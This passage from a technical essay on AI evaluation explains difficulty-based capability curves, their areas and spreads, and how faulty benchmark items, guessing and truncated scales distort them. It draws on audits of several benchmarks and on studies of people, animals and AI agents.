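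Where faulty items end up on the scale depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. If difficulty is based on a feature of the item or its author's judgement, a faulty item can land at any level. If it is based on the results of other agents, an item that all of them fail looks extremely hard. Hu and colleagues put such items at the hard end by convention. Suppose five of the 100 items at each level are faulty. Left where they are, they reduce the areas to 2.33 for X and 2.52 for Y. If all 25 move to level 5, X's area is 2.45 again and Y's is 2.59. Estimating difficulty from results therefore keeps faulty items from lowering success rates at the easy levels, but the remaining loss falls on agents that can solve the hardest items.

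### No solution, a wrong key or no solution yet

A long row of failures on an item can have several causes, and the right treatment depends on the cause.

Some problems have no solution. No three whole numbers have cubes that add up to 4, because the sum of three cubes never leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9. An item that asks for three such numbers belongs at infinity on the difficulty scale, unless "there are none" counts as correct. Other problems have no solution only because the question contains an error. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. In one chemistry question, wrong molecular masses made the equations contradict each other, and correcting the masses made the question solvable.

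An item can also have a good solution but a wrong key, the answer that the evaluator's records list as correct. Another question in the same benchmark concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The key was "less than 1", because of small numerical differences between hardware operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1. A wrong key punishes agents that know the answer and rewards those that make the same mistake. If a share f of the items has wrong keys and an agent matches them with probability q, its observed success rate is

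(1 − f) · s + f · q.

The value of q can vary considerably. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied 114 models, including six reward models, which score the answers of other models. One reward model agreed with 78% of the keys that their method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this type of benchmark. Suppose a tenth of the keys are wrong and two agents each solve 90% of the sound items. The agent that matches 78% of the wrong keys scores 89%, and the one that matches 38% scores 85%.

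Items with a wrong answer key do not have infinite difficulty, even in theory, because a program that prints the recorded wrong answer passes them. The evaluator has to repair or remove them.

Finally, a problem may be solvable although nobody has solved it yet. Mathematicians searched for decades for three cubes that add up to 42, until Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found them by computer in 2019. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Nobody could have told from the other four models' results that these five problems were solvable.

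This benchmark also avoids a common source of unsolvable items by letting an agent either prove or disprove each statement. Two of the five solutions were disproofs, and those items would have been impossible if agents had only been allowed to prove statements. A computer program checks each proof, so there is no answer key that could contain errors, but a mistake in translating a problem into the program's language could still make an item faulty.

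An unsolved problem has a finite but unknown difficulty. Setting the difficulty to infinity makes no difference while every agent fails the problem, but the first agent to solve it would get no credit, because a success at infinite difficulty adds nothing to the area.

### When the area is certain to be finite

Even with a faultless pool, the area can be infinite if the curve does not fall to zero. In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo gives conditions that rule this out.

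In this argument, every agent is a policy, meaning a way of acting that can be written as a program. A policy is acceptable for a task if its expected score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen by the evaluator. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. At each difficulty, the curve now shows the share of tasks for which the agent is acceptable.

A difficulty function is strongly bounded if, for every agent, there is some difficulty beyond which the agent is acceptable for no task. It is weakly bounded if, for every agent, there is some difficulty beyond which the agent's curve is zero. The weaker condition can hold simply because the evaluator never draws tasks above a certain difficulty. Either condition makes the area under the curve finite, because a curve that is never higher than 1 and is zero beyond difficulty h has an area of at most h.

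Suppose the difficulty of a task is the length in bits of its shortest acceptable policy. This function is strongly bounded, and the proof is short:

1. Take an agent whose program is L bits long, and any task for which it is acceptable.
2. The agent itself is then an acceptable policy of length L for this task.
3. The shortest acceptable policy cannot be longer than that, so the difficulty of the task is at most L.
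4. The agent is therefore acceptable for no task with a difficulty above L, and its area is at most L bits.

A task's difficulty depends on its shortest acceptable policy, so a task with no acceptable policy has infinite difficulty. Hernández-Orallo uses the term "hell" tasks for those that go badly whatever the agent does.

The result also holds for a version that takes all acceptable policies into account, with

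difficulty = −½ · log₂ Σ 2^(−2L(π)),

where the sum runs over every acceptable policy π and L(π) is its length. A task with a single acceptable policy of 20 bits has a difficulty of 20. If all programs of 20 bits or more were acceptable, the difficulty could be as low as 9.5. Additional acceptable policies can only lower this number, so it never exceeds the length of the shortest one, and the same proof applies.

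The bound is extremely loose for a large program. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters is at least 112 billion bits long, so the proof guarantees only that its success ends somewhere below a difficulty of roughly 112 billion. Hernández-Orallo suggests a maximum difficulty of 200 for practical tests, so an evaluator still has to test the model to find out where its curve ends.

If difficulty also counts running time, as in Levin's Kt, which adds log₂ S to the length L, an agent is no longer guaranteed to fail beyond some difficulty, because the number of steps S depends on the task. For example, a 50-bit program might open combination locks by trying every code, which takes up to 10ⁿ steps for a lock with n digits. If no other program does better, the difficulty is about 50 + 3.3n, or 83 for ten digits and 382 for a hundred. The same program opens locks of any length, so it can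 succeed at arbitrarily high difficulties.

A time limit restores the bound. If the evaluator stops every attempt after T steps, an agent of length L can pass only tasks of difficulty at most L + log₂ T. With a limit of a billion steps, the lock program can reach a difficulty of about 80, and the ten-digit lock is just out of range. Alternatively, the evaluator can set a maximum difficulty or give harder levels less and less weight.

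Scales based on human performance have no such guarantee. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes longer the more digits they have, without limit, but a short program can multiply numbers of any length if it has enough time and memory. If the test consisted of multiplications and difficulty were measured by human working time, the area under this program's curve would be infinite.

### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the curve never reaches zero, because an agent that knows nothing still gets some answers right. The guessing floor, the success rate from chance alone, is 25% with four options. If an agent knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its observed success rate is

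c + (1 − c) · s,

where c is the guessing floor. With four options, X's results would look like this:

| Level | Success rate of X without guessing | Observed success rate with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.963 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.250 |
| **Area** | **2.45** | **3.09** |

If the scale ends at 10 instead of 5, X guesses on five more levels and its observed area is 4.34. Each further level adds 0.25, so the area grows without limit as the scale gets longer. On the scale that ends at 10, even an agent that knows nothing has an area of 2.50, more than X has without guessing.

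The usual correction solves the formula for s:

s = (observed rate − c) / (1 − c).

Applied to the whole area on a scale of length W, this gives

corrected area = (observed area − c · W) / (1 − c).

For X, the result is (3.09 − 1.25) / 0.75 = 2.45 on the short scale and (4.34 − 2.50) / 0.75 = 2.45 on the long one.

Guessing also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 instances per level, the standard error of X's area rises from 0.07 to 0.12 after the correction, and to 0.17 on the longer scale. Evaluators should therefore not add many levels where an agent only guesses. They should also keep negative corrected rates, which occur by chance about half the time at such levels. Replacing them with zero adds about 0.02 per level to the area on average, or more than 0.1 over five levels.

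The correction assumes that an agent either knows the answer or picks each option with equal probability, which is false for an agent with partial knowledge. An agent that rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two is right half the time, and its corrected success rate is 33%. If it can do this at every level, its corrected area still grows without limit.

A tempting wrong option has the opposite effect. Land and Bikel point out that the floor can fall below chance when such an option attracts many models. They let the data determine each item's floor, and their method for finding wrong answer keys worked noticeably worse when they fixed every floor at chance.

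The floor can also be far higher than the number of options suggests. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the text of questions about images but not the images. The models answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. Even if all AI2D questions had four options, the standard correction for guessing would reduce 66.7% only to 56%. For a test of image understanding, the evaluator can measure the floor at each level by retesting the agent without the images.

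In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo mentions another remedy, which is to count a task as passed only if the agent scores above a threshold. If each task consists of many four-option questions and the threshold is 80%, an agent that guesses will almost never pass. The threshold has to apply to whole tasks rather than to repeated attempts at single questions, because an agent that always chooses option B would get about a quarter of the questions right on every attempt and so pass them.

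Requiring open answers prevents most lucky guesses. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, a model must submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a random number is unlikely to be right. But open answers can also cause scoring faults, because a scorer may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

### Scales that stop too early

Y's area of 2.65 is a lower bound, because Y still solves 30% of the instances at level 5. If Y's success rate kept dropping by 10 percentage points per level, it would reach zero at level 8, and the area would be 2.95. If it stayed at 30% for another ten levels, the area would be 5.65.

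If success never rises with difficulty, the area up to any chosen maximum difficulty has an upper bound. Y can add at most 5 × 0.30 = 1.50 between difficulties 5 and 10, so its area up to 10 lies between 2.65 and 4.15. With no maximum difficulty, its area could be anything from 2.65 upwards. X already fails everything at difficulty 5, so under the same assumption its measured area is complete, apart from sampling error. An evaluator can report "2.45" for X but should report "at least 2.65" or "2.65 up to difficulty 5" for Y.

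Guessing makes it harder to tell whether a curve has fallen to its floor. If Y's 30% were an uncorrected result on four-option questions, the corrected rate would be 7%. With 100 instances, the standard error of the observed rate is about 4.6 points, so 30% would not be reliably different from the 25% expected from guessing. Y might have no ability at level 5, in which case the scale would be long enough.

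Conversely, faulty items can make a scale that stops too early look complete. If all the items at the top level are broken, every agent's curve ends at zero there.

### How common faults are

Published fault rates range from about 3% to more than 40%, partly because the audits count different things. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study of ten widely used datasets that found wrong labels on 3.3% of items on average. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects, that found errors in 6.49% of the questions examined.

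*MMGist* gives the most direct evidence about items that no model solves. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 image-understanding benchmarks. They found 695 items that every model got wrong, and human reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. An item that all 12 models fail is therefore far more suspect than an average one, but deleting all 695 would also remove about 500 items with no confirmed defect.

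Yuan and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without the image and those that nearly all models solved, which left 8,831 items. Reviewers confirmed faults in 1,569 of them, or 18%. Most of these faulty items were not among those that every model failed. Discarding easy items makes a benchmark harder, but it can also raise the proportion of faulty ones, because models rarely do well on items with wrong answer keys.

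Faults were even more common in FrontierMath. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so most of the faulty ones were repairable. If all the errors had affected the expected answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the original version.

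The hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty than the others, but their faults were more often beyond repair. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the much harder Tier 4 (38%). It removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, but only five of the 128 in the lower tiers.

Land and Bikel's method flagged less than 1% of the items at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the chat section of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, it flagged 15% of the easy items and 32% of the hard ones. A single fault rate for a whole benchmark is therefore not enough to correct the area under the curve.

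Of the 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues accepted only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that came with the answer, so the 73% of items not accepted unchanged did not all have faulty scores. On items where the question or the answer was changed, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Human experts made the final decisions, but the reviewers also consulted model answers, so part of this gain could come from answer keys moving towards the answers models tend to give.

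Wang and colleagues carried out the broadest audit. An AI agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7% of them. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Some of these findings were wrong. People who checked 56 of the major issues fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The agent also missed known faults, fully identifying 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed.

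Some machine-built benchmarks have few faults. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, and reviewers judged 96 to 100% of the items in each benchmark correct. But the reviewers had help from the same language model that built the items, so they may have overlooked mistakes that this model tends to make.

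### How evaluators find faults

The methods that take the least work use results that evaluators already have. Yuan and colleagues flagged an item if all models failed it, most answers agreed on something other than the key, the answers were widely scattered, the two most common answers were nearly tied, or the scorer often could not extract an answer. These rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 items. Five AI models then judged each flagged item independently, and again after seeing each other's verdicts. People reviewed the items that at least three of the models still judged faulty. The 1,569 confirmed faults are 29% of the flagged items, so the rules alone would have removed many good items.

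Land and Bikel use a more precise signal. On a hard but sound item, success rises with ability, even if only the strongest models get it right. On an item with a wrong key, success often falls, because stronger models increasingly choose the true answer. They use an item response model with a floor c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The ceiling, d, is the success rate of an arbitrarily able model. For each item, Land and Bikel fit their statistical model once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and check which fit makes the results more probable. Of the 200 items for which the evidence most favoured a ceiling of zero, 95% had wrong answer keys, according to a strong language model that weighed the arguments for each answer. The method needs results from many different models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, its precision was 98% with all 114 models and 71% with only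 seven.

It can also flag a sound item as faulty. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option, success falls as ability rises, even though the answer key is correct. Land and Bikel think this explains six flagged questions whose answers they had assumed to be correct in GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

The method is of little use for items that every model fails, because a success rate of zero could equally mean that the answer key is unreachable or that the item is too hard for even the strongest model. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed items that all the generative models answered in the same way, and they separately examined the ones that all of them got wrong.

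Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for items whose statistics fall outside the range expected if a single ability explains the results. Up to 84% of the questions this method selected for expert review were problematic. Because the method assumes a single ability, it can also flag a sound item that requires an unusual skill. The number of items flagged can also depend on the models used. In their search for reversals, Hu and colleagues flagged 4% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group. They treat these flags as a reason to inspect an item, not as proof of a fault.

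Other methods examine the item itself, so they can find faults before any agent has taken the test. The agent used by Wang and colleagues reads the instructions, the test environment and the scoring code, and can notice, for example, that a task requires a program that is not installed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar system that compares the parts of a task with each other and also reads records of an agent's attempts, if they exist. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' agent reported major issues in 8.5% more tasks when it could see such records.

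An evaluator who checks only failed items will miss faults that raise scores. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. Insufficient tests can let wrong solutions pass. Removing only the faults that lower an agent's score would bias its area under the curve upwards, so a review should include a random sample of passed items at each difficulty level.

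Some items will remain doubtful after review, so the evaluator can compute the area with and without them. Suppose 40 of the 100 instances at level 5 are doubtful and Y fails all of them. Its success rate at that level is 30% if they count and 50% if they do not, so its area up to difficulty 5 lies between 2.65 and 2.85. X's area is 2.45 either way.

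## What the area does not show about an agent

Two agents can have equal areas even if one reliably solves easy tasks and the other fails many of them but solves some very hard ones. An evaluator can distinguish between them by computing spread and generality from the same curve.

### Equal areas from different curves

Suppose two more agents attempt the even pool. Agent F solves 49% of the instances at every level. Agent R has X's success rates in reverse order, so it does best on the hardest instances. The last row of the table applies the results to the company in the earlier example, whose requests are mostly easy.

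| Difficulty level | Success rate of X | Success rate of F | Success rate of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| **Area** | **2.45** | **2.45** | **2.45** |
| **Average on the even pool** | **49%** | **49%** | **49%** |
| **Average on the company's requests** | **85%** | **49%** | **12%** |

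Curves like those of F and R may be common in AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If difficulty is measured by human results, such a system would fail many easy instances and solve many hard ones.

The variance of an agent's results does not show the difference. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo considered the inverse of this variance as a measure of an agent's regularity. But when results are passes and fails, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is 0.25 for X, F and R. The two researchers argue that generality only makes sense in relation to difficulty. A pocket calculator counts as general at multiplication even though it fails on very long numbers, but one that could only multiply even numbers would not.

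Variance can even be misleading about generality when the items are first grouped into tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that each solve 15 of 24 items, divided into six tasks. The first agent's task scores have a variance of 0.016 and the second's 0.203, so the first looks more general. But the first agent is as inconsistent on easy items as on hard ones, and it fails every item from one domain. The second is consistently good on easy items, and its success falls sharply as difficulty rises.

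### Spread and generality

Their own measure starts from the first moment of the curve, which weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · s(h) dh.

If A is the area under the curve, then

spread = √(2M − A²) and generality = 1 / spread.

For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond it, 2M and A² both equal c², so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Moving successes from easy to hard instances without changing the area increases M, and therefore the spread.

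For a curve that never rises, the area is the mean of the agent's threshold T, and the spread has a similarly simple meaning. Since s(h) = P(T > h), twice the first moment is

2M = ∫ 2h · P(T > h) dh = mean of T².

The squared spread is therefore the mean of T² minus the square of the mean of T, which is the variance of T, so the spread is the standard deviation of the threshold. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo proves this for normally distributed thresholds, but the argument holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

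With levels one unit wide, M is the sum of the success rates, each multiplied by the midpoint of its level. For X this is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1.5 + 0.50 × 2.5 + 0.10 × 3.5 = 3.425.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| First moment M | 3.425 | 5.575 |
| Squared spread 2M − A² | 0.85 | 4.13 |
| Spread | 0.92 | 2.03 |
| Generality | 1.09 | 0.49 |

Y has the larger capability and the lower generality. The test also establishes the difference in spread much more firmly than the difference in area. The standard error of the spread is roughly

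√[Σ w² · (m − A)² · s(1 − s) / n] / spread,

where m is the midpoint of a level. This gives about 0.07 for each agent. If their results are independent, the gap of 1.11 is about eleven times its standard error, while Y's lead in area could easily be due to chance. The gap also survives the change to a logarithmic scale, which reversed the order of the areas. There the spreads are 0.50 for X and 1.08 for Y.

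Wide difficulty levels can make a small spread look larger. An agent that solves every instance up to difficulty 2.45 and none above it would solve 45% of the instances in level 3. If its curve is drawn as bars, the spread is 0.50 instead of zero. Stopping the scale too early usually makes the spread look smaller. If the 30% of Y's thresholds at difficulty 5 were really at 10, Y's spread would be 4.05.

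An agent with zero spread is easy to predict because if it solves one task, it also solves every easier one. Of two such agents, the more capable one solves every task that the other does. With larger spreads, an agent may fail some tasks that a weaker agent solves, even if the stronger agent's success rate is higher at every difficulty.

A large spread can also be useful. If a company has 100 problems at level 5 and can cheaply check the answers, it would get about 30 usable solutions from Y and none from X.

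### Normalised generality

Since spread has the unit of difficulty, it is not directly comparable between a memory test and a maze test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore compare it with the spread of a flat curve that has the same area. On a scale from 0 to q, that curve has a squared spread of A(q − A). Let

d = 1 − spread² / [A(q − A)].

Normalised generality is √d if d is positive and −√(−d) if d is negative. The printed formula requires the square root of a negative number whenever an agent does better on easier tasks. Keeping the sign outside the root avoids this and gives the stated range. The value is 1 for a clean step from success to failure, 0 for a flat curve and −1 for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks. It is 0.93 for X, 0.58 for Y, 0 for F and −0.93 for R.

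The quantity d also equals the average difficulty of the failed tasks minus that of the solved tasks, divided by half the length of the scale. With equal numbers of instances at every difficulty, X's failures have an average difficulty of 3.56 and its successes 1.40, so d is 2.16 divided by 2.5, or 0.86. Normalised generality is the square root of d, which makes weak relationships between difficulty and success look stronger than they are. At a normalised generality of 0.3, the failed tasks are on average harder than the solved ones by only 4.5% of the scale's length.

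Normalised generality also depends on where the scale ends. If the evaluator moved the end from 5 to 10 and X failed everything in the added part, X's normalised generality would rise from 0.93 to 0.98, although its area and spread would stay the same.

### People, rats and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to several sets of test results. The table lists the sets for which they derived difficulty from the tasks themselves.

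| Test | Subjects | Difficulty measure | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
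| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Share of similar flowers from other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |

A low value, like Y's irregular results, may be due to the agents or to the difficulty scale. If an agent does well in one range of a supposed difficulty scale and worse both above and below it, Halmes concludes that the scale does not measure difficulty for that agent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues count the same pattern as a lack of generality. One curve is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but if the scale works for some agents and not for others, the irregular results are probably due at least partly to the agents.

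In the maze test, each person had to find a route through a lattice that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The 23 mazes ranged in difficulty from 8.88 to 19.41. Researchers have related the difficulty of such mazes to their size, the density of dots and the number of steps required. For 13.31% of participants, normalised generality was below zero, meaning that they did worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots or staying near the middle. Chance could also explain the negative values, because 23 mazes give only a rough curve for each person. Mean normalised generality was only 0.31, so the difficulty measure seems to predict individual results poorly, although it worked well for some participants, whose generality was very high.

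The letter-series study reused results from the C-test and added 12 programs. The 48 people had a mean normalised generality of 0.45. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that followed their pattern but failed simpler ones that did not. MagicHaskeller, which writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human range in both capability and generality. Since the scale works reasonably well for people, the programs' irregular curves are good evidence of specialization.

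The object-recognition data came from an experiment by Rajalingham and colleagues with 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. Each subject saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two undistorted images showed the same object. People had the highest capability and generality. On the least distorted images, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, while none of the networks did so consistently. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 0.6 is impressive only if it has been corrected for guessing.

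The correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality in this experiment is weak evidence that the two are related, because the narrow range of difficulties may have caused it, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn. The curves also describe groups, and pooling different individuals increases the spread. If one person succeeds at every task up to difficulty 1 and fails every harder one, and another does the same at difficulty 4, each has a spread of zero, but their pooled curve has a spread of 1.5.

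In the odour task, a rat had to distinguish a new odour from those it had already met in the session. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by April, Bruce and Galizio with up to 72 odours and grouped the trials by the number of odours to remember. Most rats had nearly flat curves. This is evidence against a fixed limit on how many odours a rat can remember, and it suggests that the number of odours is a poor measure of difficulty here, at least within the tested range.

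Researchers often score this task by span length, the number of correct responses before the first mistake, minus one. This scoring relies on the curve being step-like. A rat that succeeds on 90% of trials, regardless of how many odours it has met, would on average get nine right before its first mistake. Its span length would be about eight, even though it has no capacity limit anywhere in the test. The area is no better, because it grows in proportion to the length of the scale when the curve is flat.

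In the iris results, the classifiers with the highest capability and generality changed with the difficulty measure. The task is to identify the species of 150 flowers from the size of their petals and sepals. When difficulty was the share of the ten most similar flowers that belonged to another species, a neural network had the highest capability, and a combination of a decision tree and a simple probability model had the highest generality. When difficulty was a flower's depth in a decision tree, a linear method had the highest capability and a support vector machine the highest generality. The correlation between capability and generality also changed sign.

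Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed further data, including video games and tests of great apes, and derived the difficulties from the results themselves. Mean normalised generality was often higher in these data, between 0.74 and 0.91 outside chess. The higher values are partly a product of the method. In several analyses, they turned each score into a series of passes and fails against increasingly demanding thresholds. An agent that passes a demanding threshold in a game automatically passes the easier ones in the same game, which makes its curve more like a step.

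Only one of the 13 analyses, the first iris analysis, had a clearly negative correlation between capability and generality, so there is little sign that more capable agents tend to be less consistent. People were not always the most general agents. In one comparison, simple learning programs had similar capability to people and higher generality.

### Animal-AI

The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, tested AI agents in a three-dimensional arena on tasks inspired by animal cognition. Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), reanalysed the results of 68 agents on 99 simple tasks that required reaching a visible reward. They recorded the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of or behind the agent, and plotted success against two of these features at a time.

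Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and its success declined as they became smaller or more distant. Sparklemotion succeeded and failed across the whole range with no clear pattern. A user could rely on Juohmaru for nearby, large rewards but would not know when to rely on Sparklemotion.

Burnell and colleagues also computed a capability by averaging the success rates of all the cells in such a plot. This measure had a 0.96 correlation with the ordinary success rate, so it added little for most agents. The features were more useful for predicting results on individual tasks. A model using them and the agent's identity was wrong on 19.7% of held-out results, compared with 33.6% for predictions from each agent's success rate. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the simpler method apparently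 predicted passes at random, with a probability equal to the success rate. The mean squared error, which avoids this problem, fell only from 17.6% to 14.8%.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, reanalysed 69 tasks from the same competition. They used a statistical model to estimate each agent's navigation ability, visual ability, preference for left or right, and noise (variation the model could not otherwise explain). Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of these tasks and Sparklemotion on 36%, so their success rates were no longer so similar.

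| | Juohmaru | Sparklemotion |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation ability (0 to 5.3) | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.40 ± 0.38 |
| Visual ability (0 to 1.9) | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |
| Noise | 0.26 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |

The estimated noise levels overlap heavily and differ mainly in navigation, so the plots show the contrast between a predictable and an unpredictable agent more clearly than these estimates do. The model predicted held-out tasks better than average success did for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%. Outside that range, there was little variation left to explain.

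The same article describes a test in which one team invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities. Another team tried to infer those abilities from simulated results on tasks about object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly but failed to spot agents that only imitated object permanence, for instance by going to where the reward was last visible. A curve has the same limitation, since it records how often an agent succeeds but not how it does so.

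### Does an average identify an agent's profile?

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard argue that an agent's average is not enough to identify its profile. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and the average is not enough to predict what happens when the mix of difficulties changes. The example of X, F and R supports both points.

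They go further and claim that any coherent evaluation must at least recover an agent's generality, by which they mean the reciprocal of spread. This does not follow, because spread is also a single number and different curves can share it. They also define generality differently earlier in the same article, as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is the kind of average they later reject.

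There is also an error in their formula for spread, which they say follows the 2021 article:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · s(h) dh, where h̄ = M / A.

If an agent's curve is a clean step at difficulty c, the average difficulty h̄ of the tasks it solves is c/2, and the integral is c³/12. The original formula gives zero. Under the new formula, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a spread of √(125/12) ≈ 3.23, while Y, which fails 30% of the easiest instances, has a spread of 2.20. The perfectly reliable agent would therefore count as less general than Y.

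The formula measures how widely the solved tasks are scattered around their own average difficulty, wherever that average lies. It gives the same spread of 0.29 to an agent that solves only the tasks between difficulties 0 and 1 and to one that solves only those between 4 and 5. The original formula gives 0 and 2.83. The result is also not in units of difficulty, because c³ is in units of difficulty cubed and taking the square root does not correct this. The mistake does not affect the argument against averages, but the 2021 definition is the better choice for computing generality. Hernández-Orallo has published R code for it.

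### What to report beside an area

The most useful thing to report alongside the area is the curve itself, with the number of instances at each difficulty level. Readers can then compute the spread and see at which levels the agent succeeds.

The spread is a convenient summary, but it does not distinguish failures on easy tasks from successes on hard ones. Suppose agent C solves 90% of the tasks at each difficulty up to 3 and none beyond it. Agent D solves every task up to difficulty 2.4, 10% of the tasks at each difficulty between 2.4 and 5.4, and none beyond that. Both have an area of 2.7 and a spread of 0.9. D is the better choice for easy work that nobody will check, because C fails 10% of it.

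An evaluator should therefore also report how often the agent fails on easy instances. For X, the report could give an area of 2.45, a spread of 0.92 and a failure rate of 5% at level 1. With 100 instances, the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 2% to 11%. For Y, it could give an area of 2.65 up to difficulty 5, a spread of 2.03 and a failure rate of 30% at level 1.

Failures on easy instances are also worth inspecting individually, because a few of them can increase the spread considerably. X's five failures at level 1 account for about 35% of its squared spread. If all five came from faulty items and the evaluator removed those items, X's area would rise only from 2.45 to 2.50, but its spread would fall from 0.92 to 0.81.

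## Estimating language models' abilities from rated task demands

Most questions people ask a language model make several demands at once, such as knowing some chemistry, reading a long text and doing arithmetic. A single difficulty scale cannot separate these demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates questions on 18 scales and draws a separate curve for each, which gives every model a profile of 18 abilities. The collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

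### The scales and the ratings

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two are volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer the question, and atypicality, which is high if the question is unlikely to have appeared elsewhere. A model may have memorized a question with low atypicality.

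Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high, with no upper limit), with three examples per level. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. The same question can have very different levels on different scales. A classic test of whether a child understands that someone else holds a false belief may be at level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing, for example 75% with four options.

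Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every instance on every scale, for a total of 289,944 ratings. The team then tested 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

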